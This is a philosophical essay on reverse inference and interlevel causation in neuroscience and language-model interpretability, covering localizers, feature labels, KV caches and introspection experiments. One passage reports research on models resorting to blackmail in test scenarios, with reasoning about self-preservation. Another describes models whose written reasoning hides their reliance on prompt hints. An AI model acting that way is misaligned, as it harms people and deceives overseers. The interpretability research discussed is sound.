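Poldrack wanted researchers to keep using reverse inference, but carefully. One way to strengthen an inference is to use behavioral evidence to raise the prior probability that the mental process is engaged. In a study of moral dilemmas, Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing a man off a bridge to save several others than to condemn it, whereas in less personal dilemmas they took longer to condemn than to approve. These response times made emotional conflict more plausible independently of the scans.

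The philosopher Edouard Machery defends reverse inference as a way to compare theories. For example, an area might be active in 60 percent of tasks that involve fear and 15 percent of those that involve disgust (the numbers are invented). If a new task involves fear according to one theory and disgust according to another, activity in the area favors fear by a factor of four. This evidence is useful even if the area isn't selective and also responds to surprise, music and arithmetic, because neither theory involves them.

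This is a good defense of many studies, which set one hypothesis against another. But the conclusion is weaker than people usually want. The activity favors fear over disgust without making fear probable, and if surprise also activates the area 60 percent of the time, the scan gives no reason to prefer fear to surprise. Henson (2006), writing alongside Poldrack, suggested choosing between theories by looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain, which doesn't require assigning a process to any one region.

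In decoding, researchers train a program on brain scans from known tasks and test whether it can identify the task from the whole pattern of activity in new scans. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents this as a step toward "principled reverse inference". A combination of active areas can be distinctive of a task even if each area takes part in many tasks. Decoding also tests whether the program can tell the task from its alternatives, which a single subtraction of control activity from task activity does not test.

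Most decoders choose among a few known options, such as which of several pictures a person is seeing. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* found little evidence that what these decoders learn carries over to new laboratories, designs and populations, and turned to large databases such as BrainMap for a more general method. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, likewise combined many experiments, because different mental processes often produce overlapping patterns of brain activity. More data improves the estimates of both rates in Bayes' rule but doesn't supply the prior for a new case. A decoder can also answer only in the categories that people used to label its training data.

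### Blood flow as a sign of a task

Even a perfect reverse inference would not show whether the activity contributes to the task. Brain scanners provide the best example. PET and functional MRI record the changes in blood flow or blood oxygen that follow when neurons become more active, rather than the activity of the neurons themselves.

Craver doesn't count these changes in blood flow as components because a person could do the task without them. This is plausible at least for short tasks. Blood flow peaks about five seconds after the neurons respond, and by then a volunteer asked to read a word aloud has already done so. His claim applies only to the extra flow, since nobody could read for long with no blood supply to the brain.

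"Reading increased the blood flow" describes a mechanistically mediated effect in Craver and Bechtel's sense. The firing of certain neurons is part of the reading, and it causes nearby vessels to carry more blood. Hal's glucose use was puzzling because it was both an effect of his playing and part of it. The extra blood flow is an effect of the reading but not part of it, so no whole is causing changes in its own part here, although the experiment has the same design as other top-down experiments.

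So blood flow is a good sign that a task is under way, even though it contributes nothing to the task. Conversely, an area that every task needs is a component of each task's mechanism, but its activity doesn't help identify which task is under way.

### Language units in language models

In AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, the neuroscientists' language localizer is applied to language models.

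AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all twelve items long. A "unit" is one number in the list that a layer passes on, so a model with 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated a *t*-statistic, which is the difference between its average activation on sentences and on non-words, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They called the 1 percent of units with the highest *t*-statistics the model's language network.

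They then ran the bottom-up experiment by setting those units to zero. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so when they zeroed the same number of random units. With its language units zeroed, it mostly repeated the word "fool". Across ten models, zeroing 0.125 percent of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

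This is much better evidence than a scan alone, but it doesn't show that the units are used only for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words, because it no longer understands the prompt. Researchers therefore can't run the experiment that best supports selectivity in humans on these models.

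In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle think it is a mistake to infer a language network from differences in activation. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these activations can ruin a model's performance. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick these outliers, and zeroing them would harm performance whatever their function.

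The first half of this objection seems too strong, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its *t*-statistic unchanged. The second half is harder to answer. Each layer adds to the list it receives, so setting one entry to zero also erases what all the earlier layers added to it. If the language units include a few outliers, random units are a weak comparison, and units with similarly large activations would be a better one.

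In a related study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls. They searched seven models for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with a separate search for each of 67 points of English grammar. When they split the sentences for each point in half and ran the search on each half, the two resulting lists of units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and labeled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03 percent, about what chance would give. So outliers alone don't explain the agreement between the lists.

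Zeroing the units found for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing activations with their averages, which is less destructive, also did more harm than doing the same to random units. But the average drop from zeroing ranged from 20.91 points in a Gemma model to 0.76 in a DeepSeek model. The search found equally consistent units in both models, so consistency evidently doesn't guarantee that the units matter equally.

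The method has worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) in only four of ten models, and for demanding reasoning in only three. To find theory-of-mind units, researchers compare how active units are during stories about false beliefs and during control stories about misleading photographs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) stresses that the control stories must closely match the target stories.

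In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the most responsive 1 percent of units reduced performance no more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units reduced performance the most. Zeroing the units found by the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on theory-of-mind questions more than zeroing those found by the theory-of-mind localizer.

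The small number of stories, ten of each kind, may explain part of this failure. A list of the top 1 percent of 131,072 units always has 1,310 entries, even if no unit responds to the contrast. With so few stories, many could be there by chance. Checking the list on a second set of stories, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with their sentences, would help show whether they were.

Researchers can also start from a model's components. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. If a model had a single language network, its circuits for grammatical tasks should have overlapped heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, where 1 would mean identical circuits, compared with 0.11 between circuits for grammatical tasks and circuits for tasks that need knowledge or reasoning. Yet grammatical circuits were better at one another's tasks than at knowledge or reasoning tasks,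 so they may have more in common than their connections suggest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for important attention heads by removing heads, without contrasting prompts. Removing the heads it found for one ability usually left the others largely intact, which is evidence of specificity that the localizer studies lack.

### From 80 percent to 31 percent

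A localizer can also make a unit look like a better sign of a task than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a unit is active on 80 percent of prompts that set a task and on 20 percent of other prompts. In an experiment with equal numbers of task prompts and other prompts, 80 percent of the prompts that activate the unit are task prompts.

Now suppose that the task makes up 10 percent of prompts in ordinary use. Of 1,000 prompts, 100 involve the task, and the unit is active on 80 of those and on 180 of the other 900. The probability that the task is present when the unit is active is therefore 80/260, or about 0.31. If the task made up only 1 percent of prompts, the probability would be about 0.04.

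The unit's Bayes factor is still 4, but it would have to be 81 for the probability to reach 0.9 when the task makes up 10 percent of prompts. The unit could then be active on no more than about 1 percent of other prompts. This matters for anyone who wants to use a unit to detect something rare, such as deception.

Removing the unit would not settle the question either way. Even if the model failed at the task without it, the probability would still be 0.31, because the unit also contributes to other tasks.

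### Naming features by the texts that activate them

With a localizer, researchers choose a task and look for the units that are active during it. They also do the reverse, choosing a unit and looking for the texts that activate it most. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and a language model typically reads the texts that most activate each feature and then names it.

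Naming a model feature after the texts that activate it most strongly is a reverse inference. If those texts are all about cooking, then a text is probably about cooking when the feature is very active. They don't show what the feature responds to at ordinary levels, or how often it is active on texts about cooking. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the text, which makes it easy to assume that one corresponds to the other.

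Feature labels are often too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how a bad label can pass a test. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, and the other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees.

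Features can also fail to activate on texts that fit their labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts that people couldn't tell apart from the texts that had activated a feature. Many features with clear meanings often did not activate on the new texts, and this problem got worse as the autoencoder's dictionary grew.

A feature's description also depends on the examples used to write it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a judge used each description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The judge identified 38 percent of the activating texts using descriptions from one source of examples, and 71 percent using descriptions from another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that people gave the same directions in one model very different meanings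 depending on the dataset, and that even arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a direction is part of the model's mechanism.

In the most thorough test of such labels, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 percent showed a large effect.

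Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning produces the activation

*h* = *a**v*₁ + *b**g*

where *v*₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait", and *g* varies with the content of the reasoning and is spread over *k* − 1 other directions. Training penalizes the autoencoder in proportion to how much activity it uses, with strength λ. In their simplified setting, this penalty reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is concentrated in one coordinate, so it survives, while the content is divided among many small ones. The expected sum of squares that remains from the content is at most

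*b*² × √(2/π) × exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*,  with *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

If *a* and *b* are 1, λ is 0.4 and the content has 100 directions, the cue keeps 80 percent of its size. For the content, *u* is 2, and less than 6 percent of the sum of squares remains. Real autoencoders can learn other directions, so this explains how the problem could arise but doesn't prove that it does.

For 248 of the features that didn't respond to the inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write ordinary texts that would activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that wouldn't. It succeeded often enough that they classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features. This standard is very strict. A few deliberately constructed counterexamples show that a feature isn't a perfect sign of reasoning, but they don't show how often it is wrong on ordinary text, which we need to know to apply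 Bayes' rule. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" might still contribute to the reasoning that follows. The experiments refute the simple label "reasoning feature", but Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many features.

### What access to the whole network makes easier

Poldrack had to rely on what other laboratories had published. A researcher studying a language model can record all of its activity and rerun it exactly, so she can count over a million prompts how often each unit is active with and without the task. If she suspects that a unit's activity is only a sign of the task, as blood flow is, she can switch the unit off and see whether the model still does the task. Neuroscientists can seldom run this test in people, except by studying patients with brain damage or using fairly crude magnetic stimulation.

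Disabling a part is an easy bottom-up test, but its results need careful interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. When researchers briefly silence a brain area in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the same area, the singing recovers, so the brief silencing had probably disturbed other circuits. In language models, later parts of the network can partly compensate for attention heads that researchers remove, which makes those heads look less important than they are.

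Removing a feature can also do great damage even though the model may have no part that corresponds to it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked the features a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 by how much damage their removal did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to a few enormous activations, which make one direction account for most of the variation in the network. The autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features whose other effects cancel out, so removing one feature upsets the balance and does great damage. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top features in the affected models recurred.

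A researcher with full access to a model can measure how often a unit is active on any collection of prompts, but she still has to decide which collection to use for comparison, based on the use she cares about. The 20 percent in the worked example is an average over "other prompts", and it could be 5 percent for recipes and 60 percent for legal documents.

Looking for the most responsive units can also assign many roles to one unit. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, one unit in the Gemma model was among the most responsive for 52 of the 67 points of grammar, so its activity would be little help in telling them apart. Some of the categories may also not suit the network. Units for one rule about quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", had only a 2.14 percent overlap with units for other quantifier rules, less than their 3.02 percent overlap with units for unrelated rules. Poldrack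 similarly thought that BrainMap's broad headings, such as "attention" and "reasoning", were unlikely to match the way the mind is organized.

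## How text a model has written changes its later activations

Prompt contrasts and localizers mostly record a model processing text that someone else supplied. When a model writes a long answer, its output becomes part of its input, so something the whole model has done affects what its attention heads do next. This is probably the most promising case so far for the view that wholes act on their parts.

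### From one token to the next

Language models generate text autoregressively, which means that each new token joins the input for the next one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a rule:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

*S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps, starting with the user's prompt. *M* is the model, including the random choice of a token, and ⊕ means "followed by". Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while she tries to solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval she can read the board and add one word, so what she works out helps her later only if she has written it down.

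In practice, the program reuses earlier results for the old text instead of repeating the whole calculation. At each position, an attention head computes a "key", which helps determine how large a share later positions give to that position, and a "value", the *v*ⱼ that the share multiplies. The program stores these in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the newest token. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes a step of generation as a function that takes the newest token and the cache, and returns the next token and an addition to the cache.

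Let *x* be the prompt, *A*₁ the activations at its positions, *C*₁ the keys and values stored from them, and *y*₁ the first token the model writes. *A*₂ is the activations at the position of *y*₁, and *y*₂ is the second token. The first two steps look like this:

- *x* → *A*₁ → *y*₁
- *A*₁ → *C*₁
- *y*₁ → *A*₂, and separately, *C*₁ → *A*₂
- *A*₂ → *y*₂

Attaching a time to each variable, as for the nerve membrane, turns the loop between text and activations into a chain. The first step affects the second through both the token and the cache. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the cache holds thousands of numbers for every position.

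### An output that affects later components

GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John at the store with "Mary". The duplicate token heads at the new word's position can then attend to the earlier "Mary". If a researcher replaces the new word with "Susan", these heads have no earlier copy to attend to, and their activity should change.

The researcher can type any token, whatever the network computed before it, so the token no longer depends on its usual cause, *A*₁. Replacing the token also leaves the cache for earlier positions unchanged, because attention in these models only reaches backward. The replacement can therefore affect *A*₂ only through the token, so it meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention about as cleanly as they could require. The token and the later activations also pass his test of independent fixability, since she could overwrite the activations without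 changing the token.

Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection to intervening on wholes does not apply here. They argued that nobody can change what a whole does without also changing the parts that make up its behavior. But the activations in *A*₂ do not make up the writing of *y*₁, which was over before the network computed them. So what the model wrote literally caused a change in its components. If writing "Mary" counts as something the whole model did, this is causation from a whole's behavior to its components.

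It is not the kind of causation that most philosophers ruled out, however. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim directs his argument from timing only at a whole that acts on its parts at the same moment. He thinks a whole that affects its parts later "poses no special problems" and is for that reason rather unremarkable. For example, a bird's flying in a certain direction at one moment helps cause its tail to be somewhere else a moment later, and the later tail is not part of the earlier bird.

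Generated text fits his description closely. The network wrote *y*₁ at the first step, and its heads' activity at the second step is not part of what it did at the first.

Because of the delay, Craver and Bechtel's argument from direction, which relied on wholes and components depending on each other, also does not apply here. In the unrolled graph, *y*₁ affects *A*₂ and *A*₂ affects *y*₂, but nothing later affects *y*₁. The dependence looks mutual only if we ignore the times and talk about "the text" and "the activations" in general.

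Someone might instead treat the entire answer as the behavior. Then *y*₁ acting on *A*₂ is one part of the behavior acting on another, as Craver and Bechtel would expect. Krickel would still call this interlevel causation, because she allows a stage of a behavior to act on a component. In her example, a mouse swimming through a water maze turns left, the turn changes the activity of its hippocampus, and that activity helps it find the platform. A written answer fits her account better than the touched worm did, because every token after the first follows tokens that the whole model produced.

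The case has a further limit, because the token leaves the network as an output and returns as an input. It would have the same effect if a person had typed it. As with a change of prompt, the token changes the model's input but not its mapping from inputs to outputs.

### Replacing a sentence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can manipulate this text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in the reasoning affects the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

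For a given sentence, the researchers had the model continue the text 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They kept only the cases in which the new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original, and compared the two distributions of final answers. Because the text before the sentence was the same in both sets and what the model wrote next was left to chance, the design works much like a randomized trial, with the sentence as the treatment.

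Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. With an older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect on the answer. The likely reason is that a plan often determines which calculations follow. If the model has already written that it will convert a number to decimal, it will probably do the conversion even if it has to write the next sentence again.

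In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three, and the correct answer is 19. Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance that a continuation would end in the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits.

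These results concern the effect of text on later text, so Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention to get closer to the model's components. Some heads, mostly in later layers, consistently concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often the ones that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. In another experiment, they left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence, then measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. These effects were positively correlated with the effects of having the model rewrite the same sentences in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

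A low correlation is not surprising, because the two experiments intervene on different causal paths. Rewriting a sentence changes everything that follows from it, including later sentences. Blocking attention to it removes only its direct influence on each later token, and may also put the network into a state that no text would produce.

Researchers can also write the replacement sentence themselves, so that it doesn't come from the model, but this can give misleading results. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied reasoning in scenarios where a model sometimes resorts to blackmail or reports wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, mostly had effects near zero. These sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model continued as if they weren't there or soon contradicted them. Sentences that the model generated at that point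 had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or the reporting.

Replacing a sentence with a handwritten one shows what happens when text the model didn't produce appears in its reasoning, while replacing it with a resampled one shows what would have happened if the model had written something else it could have produced itself. The near-zero effects of handwritten sentences are therefore poor evidence that the reasoning didn't influence the model's behavior. Sentences about self-preservation, which a reader might take for the motive behind the blackmail, were among the sentences that had little effect by either method.

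### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model can write out its reasoning and still reach the answer some other way. When it writes the answer, its attention heads can draw directly on the stored keys and values of the prompt, as well as on those of the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this with three variables: the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. The prompt affects the answer along the path *P* → *C* → *A* if the model uses the written reasoning to reach the answer, and directly along *P* → *A* if it doesn't.

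The typical failure in this framework starts with a misleading hint in the prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier results in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mention their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

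This figure shows that the reasoning is often an incomplete explanation, but not that it had no effect. A hint could influence the answer by changing which steps the model writes, even if none of those steps mentions the hint. Levy and colleagues give an example of text that is needed for a result but doesn't explain it. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each from the ones before it. It needs the first five to get 42, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. A second program could add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong but works just as well for the program.

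To find out whether a model's reasoning affects its answer, researchers have to change the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning, lets the model continue, and concludes that the reasoning's causal role depends on the task's difficulty. That would make sense if a model can answer easy questions from the prompt alone but needs intermediate results for hard ones.

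A fall in accuracy after such a change is ambiguous, though, since almost any disturbance can make a model do worse. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. Each intervention has a known target answer and counts as a success only if the model's answer changes to that target. For example, a step might give 12, which the remaining steps double. If changing the 12 to 15 leads the model to answer 30, the later steps evidently used the number, whereas an answer of 7 would show only that the change disrupted the model.

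None of these tests shows how much written reasoning affects answers in general. Sentence 13 clearly affected the answer to the binary problem, and the unmentioned hints clearly affected answers too. Written reasoning and unmentioned hints can both affect the same answer, because the attention heads can still access the prompt while the model reasons.

### Whether the text screens off the earlier computation

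Levy and colleagues hold that only the text carries information from one step to the next. They argue that the key-value cache is no exception, because it contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. If they are right, the text "screens off" the earlier computation, meaning that once someone knows the text, knowing how the model arrived at it doesn't help predict what comes next.

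*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that in ordinary generation, the keys and values at a position depend only on the text up to that position, because attention reaches only backward. A program that saves and reloads them will therefore produce the same continuation as one that recomputes them, provided that the calculations are exactly repeatable and both programs always pick the most probable token.

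In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five models saved answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated, on average, when it was processing its own answers. The models had no stored trace of having written the saved answers, so something about the wording must have produced the difference.

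Although the text screens off the earlier activations in this sense, they still affect later ones. In the unrolled graph, *A*₁ affects *A*₂ through the cache as well as through the token. The text makes *A*₁ uninformative only because the text normally determines *A*₁. It no longer does if a researcher alters the stored activations and leaves the text unchanged.

In a toy example, a program stores the number it receives, then writes 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. At the second step, it adds the stored number to what it wrote. Given 2, it writes 0 and ends with 2. If someone changes the stored number to 4 before the second step, the text is still "2, 0", but the program ends with 4. If it had discarded the stored number and started again from the text, it would have ended with 2.

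The same thing happens in language models when engineers try to save computation. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) studied prompts that contain a rule and an entry that can change, such as a rule to cancel an order only if its status is "pending" and an entry that gives the status as "shipped". If the status changes, the update that takes the least computation is to recompute the keys and values for that entry alone and keep the rest of the cache. Li found that after this update the model usually still acts on the old status, even though the prompt contains the new one.

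This happened because the model had already decided while processing the rest of the prompt, and had stored the decision at later positions, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 the new one, updating only the entry scored −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, and recomputing everything after the entry scored 1.0. Across three models, replacing the keys and values at the eight most influential later positions scored between 0.74 and 0.79, while replacing them at eight random positions scored no more than 0.035. When Li inserted stored activations for the opposite decision into an otherwise consistent cache, the models followed those activations rather than the status in the prompt. Li puts the entry's own contribution at under 1 percent, which seems too low as a general figure, since updating it alone scored 0.137 in one of the models.

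In this experiment, updating only the entry was enough if Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it decided. The written reasoning raised the score from 0.00 to 1.00. While writing, the model could use the updated entry again and put its new value into the text, where the decision could depend on it. The task was very simple, but this is more direct evidence that written reasoning can affect an answer than any comparison of hints.

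Whether the text screens off the earlier computation therefore depends on whether the program keeps the cache. If the program discards the cache and recomputes every activation from the text, an earlier alteration can affect later steps only by having changed a token. If it keeps the cache, the alteration can affect later steps even when every token is the same.

### Disowning a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) manipulated both the text and the activations in one experiment. He showed versions of Anthropic's Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually replied that it was an accident.

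He then repeated the conversation, this time adding a steering vector for "bread" to the activations at the positions of the original sentence, before the inserted word. He computed the vector by contrasting the request "Tell me about bread" with the same request with other words in place of "bread". With the vector added, the model disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said it.

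Lindsey used 50 pairs of a sentence and a word, and several controls make the result fairly convincing. The main control added a pattern for a different word, since a general disturbance would have had the same effect with any word. Adding the right pattern after the inserted word, at the positions of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, since the added pattern might have garbled it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in layers slightly more than halfway through the network.

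The model's reply about the word thus depended separately on the word in the text, which Lindsey had put there by hand, and on the earlier activations, which he changed without changing any text. The word's influence is a case of an earlier output, or at least a substitute for one, affecting later activations. Changing the earlier activations directly is an ordinary bottom-up manipulation.

Lindsey suggests that the model consults a record of what it had intended to say. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the model's reply depends on activations from before the word. The model may instead use the altered activations at the sentence's positions to work out afresh what it would have said. The difference does not matter here, because in both cases the same text leads to a different reply.

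G. and Lindsey got a similar result with activations from real prompts, which avoids the worry that an added pattern creates an artificial state. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". After the answer, they asked the model whether someone else had started it. On five such topics, the model assigned a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to "yes". The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, even when they replaced them only after the answer was complete.

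They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. A simpler reading is that the replacement changed which question the model seemed to have received. An answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis better than a request to think of any food. Lindsey's check that the model could still copy the sentence makes this reading less likely for his experiment, but G. and Lindsey report no such check for theirs.

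Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the cache more completely. They fixed the text of a first exchange in advance and added a pattern for a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that exchange. They removed the pattern, kept the cache and asked the model whether someone had inserted a concept. Because the text was fixed, its wording could not reveal the pattern. With no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with the pattern and 0.2 percent without it. When the prompt included a document on how a model could draw on its cached states, these probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

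The altered cache clearly affected the answer, but it is less clear how far the model was reporting on its own states. The pattern also shifted answers to some unrelated questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 25.8 percentage points. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the question about inserted concepts, which is evidence that the pattern did more than disturb the model. In the best condition, the model could also often pick the right concept from a list of nine, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that other open models could detect an inserted concept without identifying it. These models could then name the wrong concept, often a common, concrete one such as "apple".

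## Whether training lets a model's behavior change its weights

A token a model writes can change its later activations but not its weights. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on how well the whole network performs, so it is a more direct candidate than generated text for a process in which a model's behavior changes its parts.

### How gradient descent works

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeats a few steps many times. The network processes an example and produces an output. A formula called the loss gives the output a score, with lower numbers for better outputs. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers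 the loss:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

*L* is the loss, η is the step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with weight *w*ᵢ when the other weights stay the same. A weight with twice the effect on the loss moves twice as far. In practice, the program averages over a batch of examples before each step.

A network with only two weights shows the procedure in full. It takes an input *x* and returns *y* = *w*₁*w*₂*x*. Let *x* be 1, the target output 3, the loss half the squared error, ½(*y* − 3)², and the step size 0.1. The two rates are:

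∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = (*y* − 3) × *w*₂*x*  and  ∂*L*/∂*w*₂ = (*y* − 3) × *w*₁*x*

If the weights are 1 and 2, the output is 2 and the error is −1. So *w*₁ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, and *w*₂ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. With the new weights, 1.2 and 2.1, the output is 2.52. After three more steps it is about 2.98.

Each rate is the error, *y* − 3, multiplied by a factor that describes the path from that particular weight to the output. The case for downward causation relies on the error, which depends on the output of the whole network and is the same for both weights. The case against it relies on the path factor, which for *w*₁ includes the value of *w*₂.

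### What the output does to a weight

The loss is calculated from the output of the whole network. Nobody specifies what *w*₁ should be, but it changes as a result of that output. An intervention supports this description. Suppose the network outputs 2, but someone overwrites this with 2.5 before the program calculates the error. The weights are still 1 and 2, but the error is now −0.5, so *w*₁ rises by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The output therefore affects the later weight, and the overwriting affects that weight only through the output, as Woodward's conditions require.

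On the other side, the program uses the individual weights to calculate every update. It can't calculate how far to move *w*₁ without using *w*₂. The old weights, the input, the target and the update rule together determine the new weights, so by Kim's exclusion argument the behavior seems to have no further causal role. The program is also external to the network. If someone switches it off, the network will keep returning 2. And behavior in the strict sense, the mapping from inputs to outputs, changes only because the weights do. The output becomes 2.52 because the weights become 1.2 and 2.1.

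The point about the external program seems the weakest of these, because an effect that passes through something outside a system is still an effect. The point about the mapping is correct, but it concerns the weights and the mapping at the same step. Attaching times to the variables separates the two relations:

weights at step 1 → output at step 1 → error → weights at step 2 → output at step 2

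At each training step, the weights fix the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a constitutive relation. The output at step 1 affects the weights at step 2, which is a causal relation between events at different times. Craver and Bechtel could translate "the network's behavior changed its weights" much as they translated the claim about Hal's tennis. Producing the output was part of the network's behavior, and the output changed the weights through the error.

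Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, use error feedback as a model of how a mind could act on its own brain. They don't think ordinary training qualifies, because the target comes from outside the network, so they look for an error that depends only on what the network's own modules do. Their example is commutativity, the requirement that two modules give the same result when applied in either order. They trained a network to turn one picture of a letter into another, with each module replacing one of two sets of features. The median mismatch between the two orders was 0.000176 when the loss included a term for commutativity and 0.056 when it didn't.

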